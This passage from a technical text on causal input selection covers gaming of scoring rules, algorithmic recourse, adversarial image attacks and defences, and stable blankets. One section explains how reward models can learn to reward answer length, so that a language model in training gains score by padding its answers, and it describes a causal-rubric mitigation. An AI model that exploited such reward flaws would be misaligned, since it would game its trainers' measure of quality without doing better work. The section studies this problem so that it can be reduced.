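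In the recordings, the brake light is on because the driver braked earlier, and the driver is still braking because of the same obstacle. Once the model is driving, its own output controls the light. Testing on more recordings will not expose the problem, since a person was driving in those too. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in which a model that also received its recent history predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions on the road.

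To fix this, they trained a model that could work with any subset of the inputs, then picked the subset by letting the model act a few times or by asking an expert what to do. Removing the history altogether is cruder, because it also removes useful information, such as how fast other cars are moving. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues kept the history but trained the model to discard information about its previous action, which improved its performance in simulated control tasks.

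### Gaming and improvement

People can also change an input on purpose. A patient who wants a higher severity rating, perhaps to qualify for compensation, can report a cough as 2 points worse than it is. The model with all inputs then raises its prediction by 1, even though the disease has not changed.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate this kind of response from a useful one. They assume that a person with features x knows the scoring rule f and picks the change a that maximises

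f(x + a) − cost of a.

The *improvement* that a rule produces is the average value of the target after people have responded, minus its average before. (Here a higher value of the target is better, as with skill or the chance of repaying a loan.) If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it counts as encouraging *gaming*, which ordinarily means changing the prediction without changing the target. The formal definition is a little too broad, since it also includes rules that nobody responds to. And because improvement is measured as an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if some people game it, as long as others improve enough.

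Their running example is a software company that scores applicants partly on open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to raise their scores also improve their skills. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise the score without improving skill. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

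Miller and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Imagine a procedure that takes any set of data, together with the costs of changing each feature, and returns a rule that encourages improvement, or reports failure if none exists. They show that anyone with such a procedure could use it to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph:

1. Take two variables, V and W, that are joined by an arrow of unknown direction.
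2. Treat W as the target, and set the costs so that people can change V for free but would lose by changing anything else.
3. If V causes W, some change to V raises W, so a suitable rule exists and the procedure must return one.
4. If W causes V, nothing that people do to V affects W, so the procedure must report failure.

One call per arrow is enough to settle its direction. Observational data alone cannot in general do this, so the procedure must get causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. This assumption fails if, for example, W equals V multiplied by independent noise with a mean of zero.

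The theorem concerns a procedure that works for every problem, so a company could still find a good rule by luck or by experiment. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) describes how an institution could publish a series of scoring rules, watch how people respond to each, and work out the graph from the results. For one class of costs, this takes one round per feature. With linear equations and linear costs, the institution can find the best trade-offs between accuracy and improvement without learning the full graph. The method would be awkward in practice, because in the simplest version each round scores everyone on a single feature, and the institution needs to observe the true outcomes afterwards.

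### When an effect makes a good incentive

It is tempting to conclude that a model should never reward an effect of the target. Both papers give counterexamples. Yan and colleagues consider a chain

X₁ → Y → X₂, with X₂ = α·Y + noise,

and a rule that scores people only on X₂, the effect. People can spend a fixed budget of effort on raising X₁, which really improves Y, or on raising X₂ directly. With quadratic costs, they divide their effort in the ratio α to 1. If α is 0.1, the target gains about 10 percent of the greatest possible improvement. The figure is 71 percent if α is 1, and 99.5 percent if α is 10. What matters is how much a real improvement moves the score compared with faking it at the same cost.

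This helps explain why universities rely on recommendation letters. A letter is an effect of research ability, but most applicants cannot write their own, and the easiest way to get a better one may be to do better research. A self-reported cough, by contrast, takes no effort to exaggerate.

Effects also make predictions more accurate, which creates a trade-off. Yan and colleagues prove that if all the features are ancestors of the target, a model based on its direct causes is both the most accurate and the best at encouraging improvement. Once effects are available, these two aims can conflict, and the possible conflict grows with the noise in the target. In the lung model, including the cough score and pollen halves the error, but the cough score also makes the model easy to game. One compromise is to keep only effects that nobody is likely to tamper with. This is the idea behind the stable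 blanket, and it also comes up in prediction-intervention games.

An input isn't necessarily safe just because it describes a cause, either. The model receives a record of smoke exposure or lung damage, and that record is an effect of the actual exposure or damage. If workers report their own exposure, they can misreport it as easily as they can misreport a cough.

Not everyone agrees that gaming is wrong. Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge gaming from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and they cite work arguing that users can have legitimate reasons to exert control over a decision rule.

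### Advice on how to change a decision

A lender that rejects an applicant may tell them what to change to be accepted. Researchers call such advice *recourse*. The simplest version searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the model's decision. A more careful version, *causal recourse*, accounts for how changing one input would alter the others. Both are designed to change the prediction, so they recommend altering an effect of the target whenever that is the easiest way to do it.

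An input that only shares a cause with the target creates the same problem. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an insurer whose model assigns minivan owners a lower risk because defensive drivers tend to buy minivans. Based on the model, the insurer could advise a reckless driver to buy a minivan, which would not improve their driving.

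König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) give a medical example in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. A hospital wants to admit only visitors without Covid, and its model uses each visitor's vaccination status and symptoms. In their invented data, 95 percent of infected people and 5 percent of uninfected people have symptoms. The model learns to admit everyone without symptoms. Since hiding symptoms is easier than getting vaccinated, causal recourse recommends that each rejected visitor suppress the symptoms, for instance with cough drops.

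Before the rejected visitors followed the advice, the model had correctly classified about 95 percent of them as infected. Afterwards it admits all of them and is right about only the 5 percent it had wrongly rejected. If the hospital then retrains the model on data that include these visitors, the new model turns away anyone unvaccinated, with or without symptoms. By the equations in the example, only about 13 percent of those who took the advice were already vaccinated, so the advice would no longer work for the other 87 percent.

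*Improvement-focused recourse* instead looks for the easiest action that gives the person a chosen probability of a good outcome in reality. Only changing causes of the target can achieve that, so it never recommends cough drops. König and colleagues compared the two approaches on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The table shows their results for a chosen probability of 90 percent. "Causal" is causal recourse and "ICR" is improvement-focused recourse. The refitted models are other models trained on the same original data.

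| Dataset | Improved: causal | Improved: ICR | Accepted by refitted models: causal | Accepted by refitted models: ICR | Cost: causal | Cost: ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three causes | 47% | 90% | 72% | 98% | 2.36 | 3.70 |
| two causes, one effect | 24% | 91% | 71% | 100% | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| programming skill | 0% | 96% | 70% | 96% | 0.10 | 10.38 |
| Covid | 0% | 89% | 100% | 89% | 0.55 | 1.61 |

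In the programming data, causal recourse recommended that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, and none became skilled enough for the job. ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience, which took about a hundred times as much effort under weights that the researchers chose. Even when all the inputs were causes, causal recourse improved the outcome for only 47 percent of people, because its recommendations are designed to move them just past the model's threshold of a 50 percent probability.

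König and colleagues conclude that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice that games the first one. Their results are less clear, since the refitted models accepted 70 percent of such applicants in the programming data and nearly all of them in the Covid data. The training data for these models included nobody who had followed the advice, so the models still relied on symptoms or GitHub profiles. The hospital example is a fairer test because its retraining data includes such people, but it is only one invented case.

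An ordinary model can accept people who have really improved even if it uses effects of the target, as the lung model shows. If treatment lowers lung damage by 1, severity and the cough score each fall by 1. The model with all inputs therefore lowers its prediction by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. König and colleagues prove a general version of this result for interventions on causes, provided that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. But the lung model also lowers its prediction when a patient takes cough syrup, which reduces the cough score without changing severity.

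Their approach leaves the accurate model in place and restricts the advice, but it requires at least a correct causal graph. People can also still discover the easier trick for themselves, and the advice tells them less about the model. Someone whom a model rejects because of their country of origin needs to know that to contest the decision, so König and colleagues recommend offering a separate explanation for this purpose.

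### What retraining does

Retraining reduces the error that gaming causes but does not eliminate it. Suppose that half the patients in the lung model, chosen at random, add 2 to their cough score. The error of the model with all inputs rises from 0.5 to 1, the same as that of a model using lung damage alone. When the clinic retrains on the new data, the weight on the cough score falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and the error drops to 0.67. The retrained model also subtracts the average exaggeration from everyone's cough score, so it rates honest patients 0.33 too low and exaggerators 0.33 too high.

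If people respond to the new weights, the clinic has to retrain again. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study this cycle for linear scoring models. They look for a *stable* model, which retraining would leave unchanged because it already fits the behaviour it produces. In their setup, the effects of every action spread through a causal graph to other features and possibly to the outcome.

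In tests on simulated loan applications and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, an ordinary model did worse relative to the stable one as people's responses grew stronger. On the simulated loans, full retraining failed to converge when responses were strong, although small adjustments at each step made steady progress. The theory guaranteed convergence only for responses hundreds of millions of times weaker than these, so it is little help in predicting when retraining works in practice.

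The study is better evidence about accuracy than about gaming. It concludes that causal modelling reduces the incentive to game, but its main results measure prediction error and the size of people's actions, not how much of an increase in score reflects real improvement. It also assumes that the causal graph is known. For the Taiwanese clients, it replaced the recorded defaults with probabilities from a logistic regression on the same features, so the experiment does not show how real borrowers would respond or whether they would repay.

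### Small changes to images

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people see no difference. One hypothesis is that these *adversarial examples* exploit patterns that predict the label without causing it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, express it as a graph:

style → image ← content → label

Content is what makes an image a picture of a dog, and style is everything else that shapes the image. The two are independent, but both cause the image, which makes it a collider, so they become associated once a model conditions on it. Style therefore plays the same role as pollen in the lung model. A classifier that uses style predicts well until someone changes the relationship between style and label, which on this account is what the attacker does.

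The best-known evidence comes from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who altered training images slightly so that a classifier mistook each one for another class, then labelled each image with that class. A new classifier trained only on these mislabelled images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the changes must have contained patterns that predict the class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this is not true of all attacks by building changes that fooled a classifier but gave a new one nothing useful to learn.

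Both experiments show that a pattern can be predictive and easy to disturb, but they don't show that the patterns are non-causal, since a cause can also be both. The graph is also an assumption. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) explains the same attacks with a different graph, in which style is a common cause of the image and the prediction.

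Hua and colleagues built a defence on this idea. They add random noise inside the network and train it to respond consistently, to separate content from style. The table shows accuracy on pictures of digits and clothes before and after a strong attack that adjusts the pixels in 20 steps. The information bottleneck is the same method without the causal part, and adversarial training means training on attacked images with their correct labels.

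| Method | Digits, unaltered | Digits, attacked | Clothes, unaltered | Clothes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 95.1% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| information bottleneck | 98.7% | 41.8% | 94.4% | 4.0% |
| with the causal part | 98.9% | 53.7% | 94.1% | 14.1% |
| adversarial training | 93.9% | 69.8% | 87.2% | 41.9% |

The causal part helps, but the attack still succeeds on almost half the digits and most of the clothes. Adversarial training, which needs no causal graph, resists the attack much better but somewhat reduces ordinary accuracy. The gain from the causal part is also hard to interpret, because penalising inconsistent responses to noise makes a network smoother, which could protect it whether or not it has learned to ignore style. The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose is similarly ambiguous, since they note that it is closely related to existing forms of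 adversarial training.

Restricting a model to causes removes one weakness, but the model could still be attacked. An attacker could edit a lung scan, which changes the measurement without changing the lungs. An attacker could also exploit errors in the fitted weights. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, all of them true causes, and each estimated weight is off by 0.01. Raising every input whose weight is too high by 0.01, and lowering every input whose weight is too low by the same amount, would raise the prediction by 1 unit relative to the outcome (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01).

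### When the inputs are pixels or words

A table of patients has a column for the cough score, which a clinic can delete. A photograph has no column for style. The same pixel may show fur in one picture and grass in the next, and deleting it would remove both. Researchers therefore try to change one *concept* at a time. Moraffah and colleagues describe a measure called the causal concept effect, which is the average output of a classifier when a concept is present minus the average when it is absent:

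E[f(image) | do(concept = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(concept = 0)].

To estimate a concept's effect on a model's prediction, researchers need pairs of images that differ only in that concept, and they usually have to generate them with another model. If the generator also changes the background whenever it adds a dog, the estimate combines the effects of the dog and the background. A large estimated effect, like a large SHAP value, does not mean that the concept causes the true label.

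Moraffah and colleagues describe a method for text that compares documents containing a certain word with similar documents that lack it. It matches the documents by how likely the word was to appear given the rest of the text, then tests whether their labels differ. This can expose a word that predicts the label only because it tends to appear alongside other words, but it cannot correct for differences that don't appear in the text.

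Whether a word causes the label also depends on where the label comes from. If customers write a review and choose a star rating, their satisfaction causes both the words and the stars, so the words are non-causes of the rating. If an employee reads the review and labels it "angry", the words cause the label.

This distinction matters for *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score a language model's answers during its training. People often choose the longer answer, partly because good answers tend to contain more detail, so a reward model can learn to give points for length itself. If it adds 0.01 points per word, padding an answer with 200 empty words raises its score as much as a real improvement worth 2 points, and training will push the language model towards whichever is easier to produce.

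Length can't be removed from a reward model's inputs, because the model takes in the whole answer. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead. They had a language model list the qualities that make an answer good and write versions that differed in one of them, so that the reward model would learn to respond to each quality. They also added pairs that differed mainly in superficial ways and labelled them as ties. These changes raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 percent.

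The approach relies on a language model's opinion about what causes quality, and in some cases it has to depart from the recorded choices. If people prefer longer answers, length is a cause of their choices, so selecting causes of the recorded target would keep it, even though length doesn't cause the quality that the developers wanted those choices to measure.

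## Deciding which inputs to exclude

The right inputs depend on what the model is for. The lung clinic may want the best possible estimate of severity this month, an estimate that stays reliable when the cough recorder is faulty, an explanation of why some patients get worse, or advice for an employer.

*PRISM* (2026), which describes a method for making privacy-protecting synthetic data, gives a short version of this choice. The method uses the target's parents if the builder knows them and expects conditions to change, and the Markov boundary if the builder knows the graph and expects conditions to stay the same. Without a graph, it picks inputs that predict well, which the paper does not claim are causes. The table below adds purposes other than prediction and a middle option for when only some inputs are at risk.

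| Purpose | Inputs to use | In the lung model |
|---|---|---|
| predict under unchanged conditions | Markov boundary | X, S and W |
| predict when conditions may change or people may manipulate inputs | stable blanket | X if the cough score is at risk, otherwise X, S and W |
| explain why outcomes occur | parents for direct effects, all ancestors for total effects | X, or A and X |
| advise people what to change | all ancestors, plus a graph of how they affect one another | A and X |

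### The case for each set

A model that uses only the target's direct causes is the easiest to interpret causally. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, show when a change in a model's prediction equals the causal effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed. Besides the usual assumptions that link a causal graph to data, their result requires that the inputs include every direct cause of the target and that the target not affect any input. The model builder does not need to include indirect causes or know how the inputs affect one another.

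In the lung model, lung damage (X) meets both conditions, either alone or together with smoke exposure (A). Adding the cough score (S) violates the second condition and lowers the weight on lung damage from 1 to 0.67. The result applies to neural networks as well as to readable formulas, because the causal interpretation depends on which inputs the model has, not on whether anyone can read the model. The first condition is harder to meet, because few datasets contain every direct cause.

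These are direct effects, so smoke exposure still gets zero. Estimating total effects requires all the target's ancestors and a causal graph. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) fit one structural causal model to the data and use it to compute do-Shapley values, which measure how the target changes when someone sets the inputs. They use salaries to illustrate why this is needed. Older employees may be more likely to have a degree, so a common version of SHAP changes its estimate of an employee's age when it takes the degree into account, even though giving someone a degree does not change their age.

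Parafita and colleagues prove that any input that is not an ancestor of the target has a do-Shapley value of zero, so one can remove these inputs before the calculation. In the lung model, that leaves only smoke exposure and lung damage. The method requires a known causal graph, and an exact calculation may have to consider every subset of the inputs.

The reason to use the Markov boundary is accuracy. In the lung example, a model that uses it has half the error of the parents-only model, and no other input can improve its predictions as long as conditions stay the same.

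Using every available input requires no causal judgement, and it helps when a measurement is poor or somebody has misjudged an input's role. If the training data come from varied settings, the model may also learn by itself to rely less on an unstable effect. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, work this out for a target Y = X + noise and an effect of it that also shifts from one environment to another. With noise of variance 1 throughout, a linear regression on the pooled data gives the effect a weight of

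1 / (2 + V),

where V is the variance of the shifts in the training data. The weight is 0.5 if there are no shifts and 0.1 if V is 8. However, a shift of 10 in a new environment would still move the second model's predictions by 1, so this protection works only if the training data already contain shifts about as large as those to come.

### Building the stable blanket

Excluding every effect of the target is unnecessary if only some of them are at risk. Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket for this situation. To find it:

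1. Draw the causal graph and mark every input that people may manipulate, or whose equation may differ in a new environment. The target's own equation must stay the same.
2. Remove every marked child of the target, along with all of that child's descendants.
3. From the remaining inputs, keep the target's parents, its children, and those children's other parents.

If nobody can tamper with the cough score (S) and its recorder is reliable, the second step removes nothing, and the stable blanket is X, S and W, the same as the Markov boundary. If either condition might fail, the step removes S and anything downstream of it, such as a record of who received cough syrup. Pollen (W) was useful only for interpreting the cough score, so it is removed too, leaving only X.

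Marking pollen changes nothing, because pollen is not a child of the target. A bad pollen season changes W and S, but the relation between severity and the combination of X, S and W stays the same. If the model kept S without W, the relation it uses would no longer be stable.

The stable blanket and the set of parents are always *invariant sets*, meaning that each has the same relation to the target in every environment considered. The stable blanket equals the Markov boundary when no inputs are marked and shrinks to the parents when every input is marked.

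The stable blanket is most useful between these extremes. Suppose the clinic also has a blood marker, B = Y + noise of variance 1, which a laboratory measures and patients cannot influence. Patients could still influence the cough score, so the stable blanket consists of X and B.

| Inputs | Error now | Error if cough scores become random |
|---|---|---|
| parents: X | 1 | 1 |
| stable blanket: X, B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
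| Markov boundary: X, B, S, W | 0.33 | 1.44 |

The stable blanket has half the error of the target's parents in both cases. The Markov boundary is still better on average if fewer than 15 percent of patients attend clinics with broken recorders.

### Prediction as a game

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study what happens when people respond to a model. A *leader* publishes a prediction function f. A *follower* examines it, then changes some of the inputs to suit their own goal. The leader knows which inputs the follower can change but may not know the goal.

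Each possible response creates an environment e. Let R(f, e) be the leader's expected error in that environment and V(f, e) the follower's payoff. The follower chooses an environment with the highest payoff, and the leader wants

the f that minimises R(f, e), where e maximises V(f, e).

If several environments give the follower the same payoff, the leader counts the one with the largest error.

In their main example, an insurer predicts whether a driver will make a claim from the colour of the car and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who can request quotes online may add safety features, which lowers both the premium and the risk, or choose a different colour, which lowers only the premium.

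Kühne and colleagues also describe a real case from US credit scoring. Scores have traditionally counted accounts on which the applicant is only an "authorized user", someone who may use another person's card without being liable for the debt. For $1,000 to $2,000, some companies add applicants in name only to a stranger's well-managed account. Brevoort, Avery and Canner, whom they cite, estimated that adding one such account moves 28 percent of subprime borrowers into a better credit category without changing how they repay.

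The scoring company FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might violate a rule protecting people who share accounts with a spouse, it gave the accounts less weight instead. Excluding them made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, but it significantly reduced accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own. Before excluding an input, a builder should check which groups the model becomes less accurate for, as well as how much average accuracy changes.

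### Why the stable blanket is never worse than the parents

Kühne and colleagues call the target's manipulable children and everything downstream of them *forbidden descendants*. They prove that among all predictors that use no forbidden descendants, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest expected error in every environment. The argument has three steps:

1. Once the stable blanket is known, the environment provides no further information about the target. The best prediction from these inputs is therefore the same function everywhere.
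2. Once the stable blanket is known, the other permitted inputs add nothing either.
3. The function from the first step is therefore also the best prediction from all permitted inputs, in every environment.

The parents are permitted inputs, so a predictor based on them can match the stable blanket but never beat it.

This compares the two predictors in the same environment. In the game, the follower might respond differently to each, so the leader could end up worse off with the generally better predictor. Kühne and colleagues rule this out for two kinds of follower.

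- Some followers want to make the leader's error as large as possible. The stable blanket has an equal or smaller error in every environment, so its largest error is also equal or smaller.
- Others want a high (or low) average prediction, minus the cost of the changes they make. For both predictors, the average prediction in each environment equals the average outcome there. The follower therefore has the same payoffs either way and chooses the same environment, where the stable blanket is at least as accurate.

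The insurance customer and the credit applicant are followers of the second kind. Whichever of the two predictors is used, they can change the average prediction only by changing the average outcome.

With other goals, using only the parents as inputs can work better. In one of the paper's examples, the follower sets a switch to 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 if the switch is at 0, and with probability 1/3 if it is at 1. A second input reveals the outcome when the switch is at 1 and nothing when it is at 0. The follower wants the average *squared* prediction to be small.

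If the leader uses only the switch, which is the parent, the follower sets it to 1 and the leader's squared error is 0.22. If the leader uses the stable blanket, which contains both inputs, setting the switch to 1 would produce perfect predictions of 0 and 1, whose average square is 1/3. The follower prefers a constant prediction of 1/2, whose square is 1/4, so it sets the switch to 0. The leader's error is then 0.25, higher than with the switch alone, because using the better predictor leads the follower to avoid the environment where it works best.

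The leader must also know the graph that will hold after people start responding, and their responses may add arrows to it. For example, a customer might start choosing the car's colour according to how many safety features it has. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same if no new arrow starts at the target or at a forbidden descendant, and the new arrows create no cycle. They consider these conditions realistic when somebody completes an application before submitting it, but less realistic when people change one answer, see how the system responds, and then change another.

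### When a forbidden descendant would have helped

A forbidden descendant contains real information about the target, so a predictor that uses it might still have a smaller worst-case error. Kühne and colleagues prove that no predictor can beat the stable blanket's worst case if two conditions hold:

- Whatever the environment, the follower could also turn all the manipulable children of the target into pure noise and leave everything else alone.
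- No other child of the target is downstream of a manipulable one.

In the environment with pure noise, the forbidden descendants are useless, so no predictor can do better there than the stable blanket. The stable blanket's error is the same with or without the noise, so every other predictor's worst-case error must be at least as large.

The broken cough recorder is an environment of this kind. If it can occur, no model in the original lung example (without the blood marker) can guarantee an error lower than the parents-only model's error of 1. Suppose instead that, at worst, every patient adds the same amount, up to 1 point, to their cough score. The model with all the inputs then has an error of at most 0.75, so excluding the cough score would be too cautious.

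The second condition matters too. The paper's abstract counterexample could describe a medical test. Half the patients have a disease, and patients decide whether to fast before the test, perhaps depending on how ill they feel. The test is always right if they fast and wrong 10 percent of the time if they don't. Fasting is a manipulable child of the disease, and the test result is downstream of fasting, so both are forbidden as inputs. This leaves the stable blanket empty, so the model predicts a 50 percent chance of disease for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25.

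A better predictor uses the test result as its prediction if the patient fasted, and otherwise gives a probability of 90 percent after a positive result and 10 percent after a negative one. Its error never exceeds 0.09, however patients decide whether to fast. The definition of the stable blanket excludes a very good test because patients can influence its accuracy.

Kühne and colleagues show that, when predicting a number with squared error, every graph that violates the second condition allows a case like this. The same graph also allows cases in which the stable blanket is the best choice, so the graph alone does not determine whether to use it. If an input is forbidden only because it lies downstream of a manipulable one, the builder should estimate how far manipulation could realistically distort it.

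### Simulations and the light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues simulated the game with five inputs: two parents of the target, two children, and an effect of one of the children. The follower could shift one parent and the child that had the further effect. The stable blanket therefore consisted of both parents and the other child. For the linear version, the published equations imply these errors:

| Inputs | Error before any response | Error if the follower adds 1 to the manipulable child |
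|---|---|---|
| parents | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| stable blanket | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| all five | 0.016 | 0.35 |

The follower in the simulations was a neural network that learned the most effective shifts within a set limit. Its shifts could not affect the error of the models that used only the parents or only the stable blanket, but the error of the model with all five inputs rose sharply as the limit increased.

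The ranking was similar when the relations were nonlinear and the leader had to learn them from data, but the two stable models were now affected to some extent. The follower could shift patients' data into regions where the fitted model was inaccurate or where the safe child was less informative about the target. More training data made both of these models steadier but did not help the model with all five inputs.

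The team also played the game on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and light sensors at three positions. The target was whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeded a threshold. The inputs were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the infrared and visible-light readings at the second and third positions. The follower aimed for low average predictions and could alter the readings at the third position by choosing from up to 49 combinations of settings for an extra lamp and a polarising filter.

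The device's makers had published a partial causal graph and warned that missing arrows did not rule out other influences. If the graph were complete, sensor readings at different positions would be related only through the light source, and the stable blanket would be the three brightness settings. But tests showed that the readings were still related after accounting for brightness. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. If they are right, the stable blanket should also include the readings at the second position, which contain information about the hidden cause and cannot be altered by the follower.

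The follower could lower the average prediction only when the leader used all the inputs, and with a wide choice of settings, the model with all the inputs had the largest error. The model based on the incomplete graph was stable but less accurate than one that also used the second position. A different error in the graph, mistaking a manipulable effect for a cause, would have kept that effect in the model and could have made the predictions unstable. A method that searches the data for stable sets of inputs, without using a graph, chose the brightness settings and the second position, and matched the best model.

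### Hidden causes and feedback

*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the definition to graphs with unmeasured variables, feedback loops or both. Graphs with feedback loops but no unmeasured variables still have a single smallest stable set, which Xiang finds by treating all the variables in a loop, such as price and supply, as one unit.

When some variables are hidden, there may be no stable set of inputs. Suppose that age, which is unrecorded, affects both lung damage and severity, and that a new treatment changes lung damage in some clinics. If lung damage is excluded, the model can't capture the effect of the treatment on severity. Including it means conditioning on a collider between treatment and age, so patients with the same lung damage may have different expected severity in different clinics, and none of the other inputs fixes this.

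Other graphs have several stable sets, none of which contains all the others. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, the strength of a single arrow determines which of two sets is better. The first set's error is 0.2 when the strength is 2 and 0.8 when it is 0.5, while the second set's error is 0.75 in both cases. A graph shows that the arrow exists but not how strong it is, so the builder needs data to choose between the sets.

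### Stable predictions with misleading explanations

An effect of the target can be safe for prediction and still produce an anti-causal explanation. The model with lung damage and the blood marker computes

Ŷ = 0.5·X + 0.5·B.

A broken cough recorder does not affect predictions based on the marker, and patients cannot manipulate the marker. But including it halves the weight the model gives to lung damage, just as including the cough score did. If a drug later lowered the marker without treating the disease, the marker would no longer be reliable for prediction either.

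The clinic can use two models, one that predicts severity from X and B and one that explains it from X alone. If a patient has lung damage of 2 and a marker of 6, where the averages are zero, the predictive model gives 4 and the explanatory model gives 2. The clinic can report that lung damage accounts for 2 points of the predicted severity, and that the marker is evidence of another 2 points whose cause nobody has measured. If the clinic charted only the weights in the predictive model, it would instead attribute 1 point to lung damage and 3 to the marker.

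### A rule for one input

To decide about a single input, go down this table and stop at the first condition that applies.

| Condition | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| its value will not exist when the model has to predict, or it records the outcome or people's response to it | exclude | billing codes, antibiotic orders |
| somebody could falsify the record and has a reason to | exclude | self-reported smoke exposure in a compensation claim |
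| it affects the target partly through a decision that the model will inform | keep and label | asthma in the pneumonia model |
| it is a direct cause | keep | lung damage |
| it is an indirect cause, and the purpose is to estimate total effects or give advice | keep and label | smoke exposure, for an employer |
| it is an indirect cause, and other inputs accurately measure every route to the target | exclude | smoke exposure, with exact lung scans |
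| it is any other indirect cause | keep and label | smoke exposure, with poor lung scans |
| it is not a cause, and the purpose is to explain or advise | exclude | blood marker, pollen |
| it is an effect of the target, and it or something between them may change separately from the target | exclude | cough score from an unreliable recorder |
| it is any other effect of the target | keep and label | blood marker, for prediction |
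| it is another cause of an effect that the model uses | keep and label | pollen, alongside a reliable cough score |
| it only shares a cause with the target, which no input measures well, and the link is likely to last | keep and label | yellow fingers, if nobody recorded smoking |
| none of the above | exclude | pollen, without the cough score |

The label should give the reason the input is there, for example "evidence of the disease, not a cause" or "acts through lung damage". For asthma, it should include a warning that the estimated effect depends on how hospitals currently treat asthma patients.

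Excluding one input can change the decision about another, as with the cough score and pollen, so the builder should recheck the remaining inputs after each exclusion.

If experts disagree about an input's role, the builder can apply the table once for each plausible role. If the decisions differ, the choice depends on whether wrongly keeping the input or wrongly excluding it would do more harm. A clinic that can quickly notice and correct bad predictions may prefer to keep a disputed input. A lender has more reason to exclude one that applicants have a strong incentive to manipulate.

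## Selecting inputs from data when the causal graph is unknown

Applying the rules for excluding inputs requires knowing each input's causal role. With hundreds of inputs and no causal graph, a builder may want an algorithm to infer these roles from the data. How much it can infer depends on assumptions that the builder can only partly test with the data.

Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, illustrate the problem with two models in which all the noise follows a bell curve:

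- X has variance 1, and Y = X + noise of variance 1.
- Y has variance 2, and X = 0.5·Y + noise of variance 0.5.

X causes Y in one model and Y causes X in the other, but in both models X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The data therefore look the same, and no amount of data on X and Y can show which model is right.

With more variables, the data can reveal some of the directions. Three graphs imply the same independencies as the lung model:

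- A → X → Y → S ← W
- A ← X → Y → S ← W
- A ← X ← Y → S ← W

The cough score (S) is an effect of severity (Y) in all three graphs. Pollen (W) and severity are independent but become dependent given the cough score, and only a collider at S produces that pattern. Lung damage (X) causes severity in two of the graphs and results from it in the third. The Markov boundary is X, S and W in all three, so an algorithm can find it without determining whether lung damage is a cause or an effect of severity. Even these conclusions assume faithfulness and no unmeasured common causes.

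### Searching for the Markov boundary

*Grow-Shrink*, an algorithm from 1999, builds the boundary with tests of conditional independence:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Grow: add any input that is still associated with the target given the inputs already in the set. Repeat until no more qualify.
3. Shrink: remove any input that is independent of the target given the rest of the set.

Suppose it tests the lung clinic's inputs in the order A, W, X, S. It adds smoke exposure (A), which correlates with severity, and skips pollen (W), which doesn't. It then adds lung damage (X) and the cough score (S). On the next pass it adds pollen, which is informative now that the cough score is in the set. Finally, it removes smoke exposure, which is redundant given lung damage.

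The result is an unlabelled mixture of causes, effects and other causes of those effects. *HITON-MB* first finds the target's parents and children, which stay associated with the target whatever else is known, and then looks for the children's other parents. This separates pollen from the rest but does not distinguish lung damage from the cough score.

Both algorithms assume faithfulness. Grow-Shrink fails on the earlier example where the target is the product of two inputs that are each −1 or +1, because neither input is associated with the target on its own. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) modifies Grow-Shrink to consider adding several inputs at once, which requires more tests.

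A more common problem is lack of data. Conditioning on ten yes/no inputs divides the patients into 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty. Tests on so little data often miss real associations, so the algorithm leaves out inputs that belong in the boundary. Ling, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Causal Feature Selection*, note that algorithms like Grow-Shrink need exponentially more data as the boundary gets larger. Algorithms like HITON-MB reduce this problem by splitting the search. Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. With 100 irrelevant inputs and a 5 percent threshold, about five will pass a single round of tests by chance.

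### Recovering the whole graph

Other algorithms try to reconstruct the graph of all the variables, from which one could read off the target's parents and ancestors. The best known is *PC*, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works in three steps:

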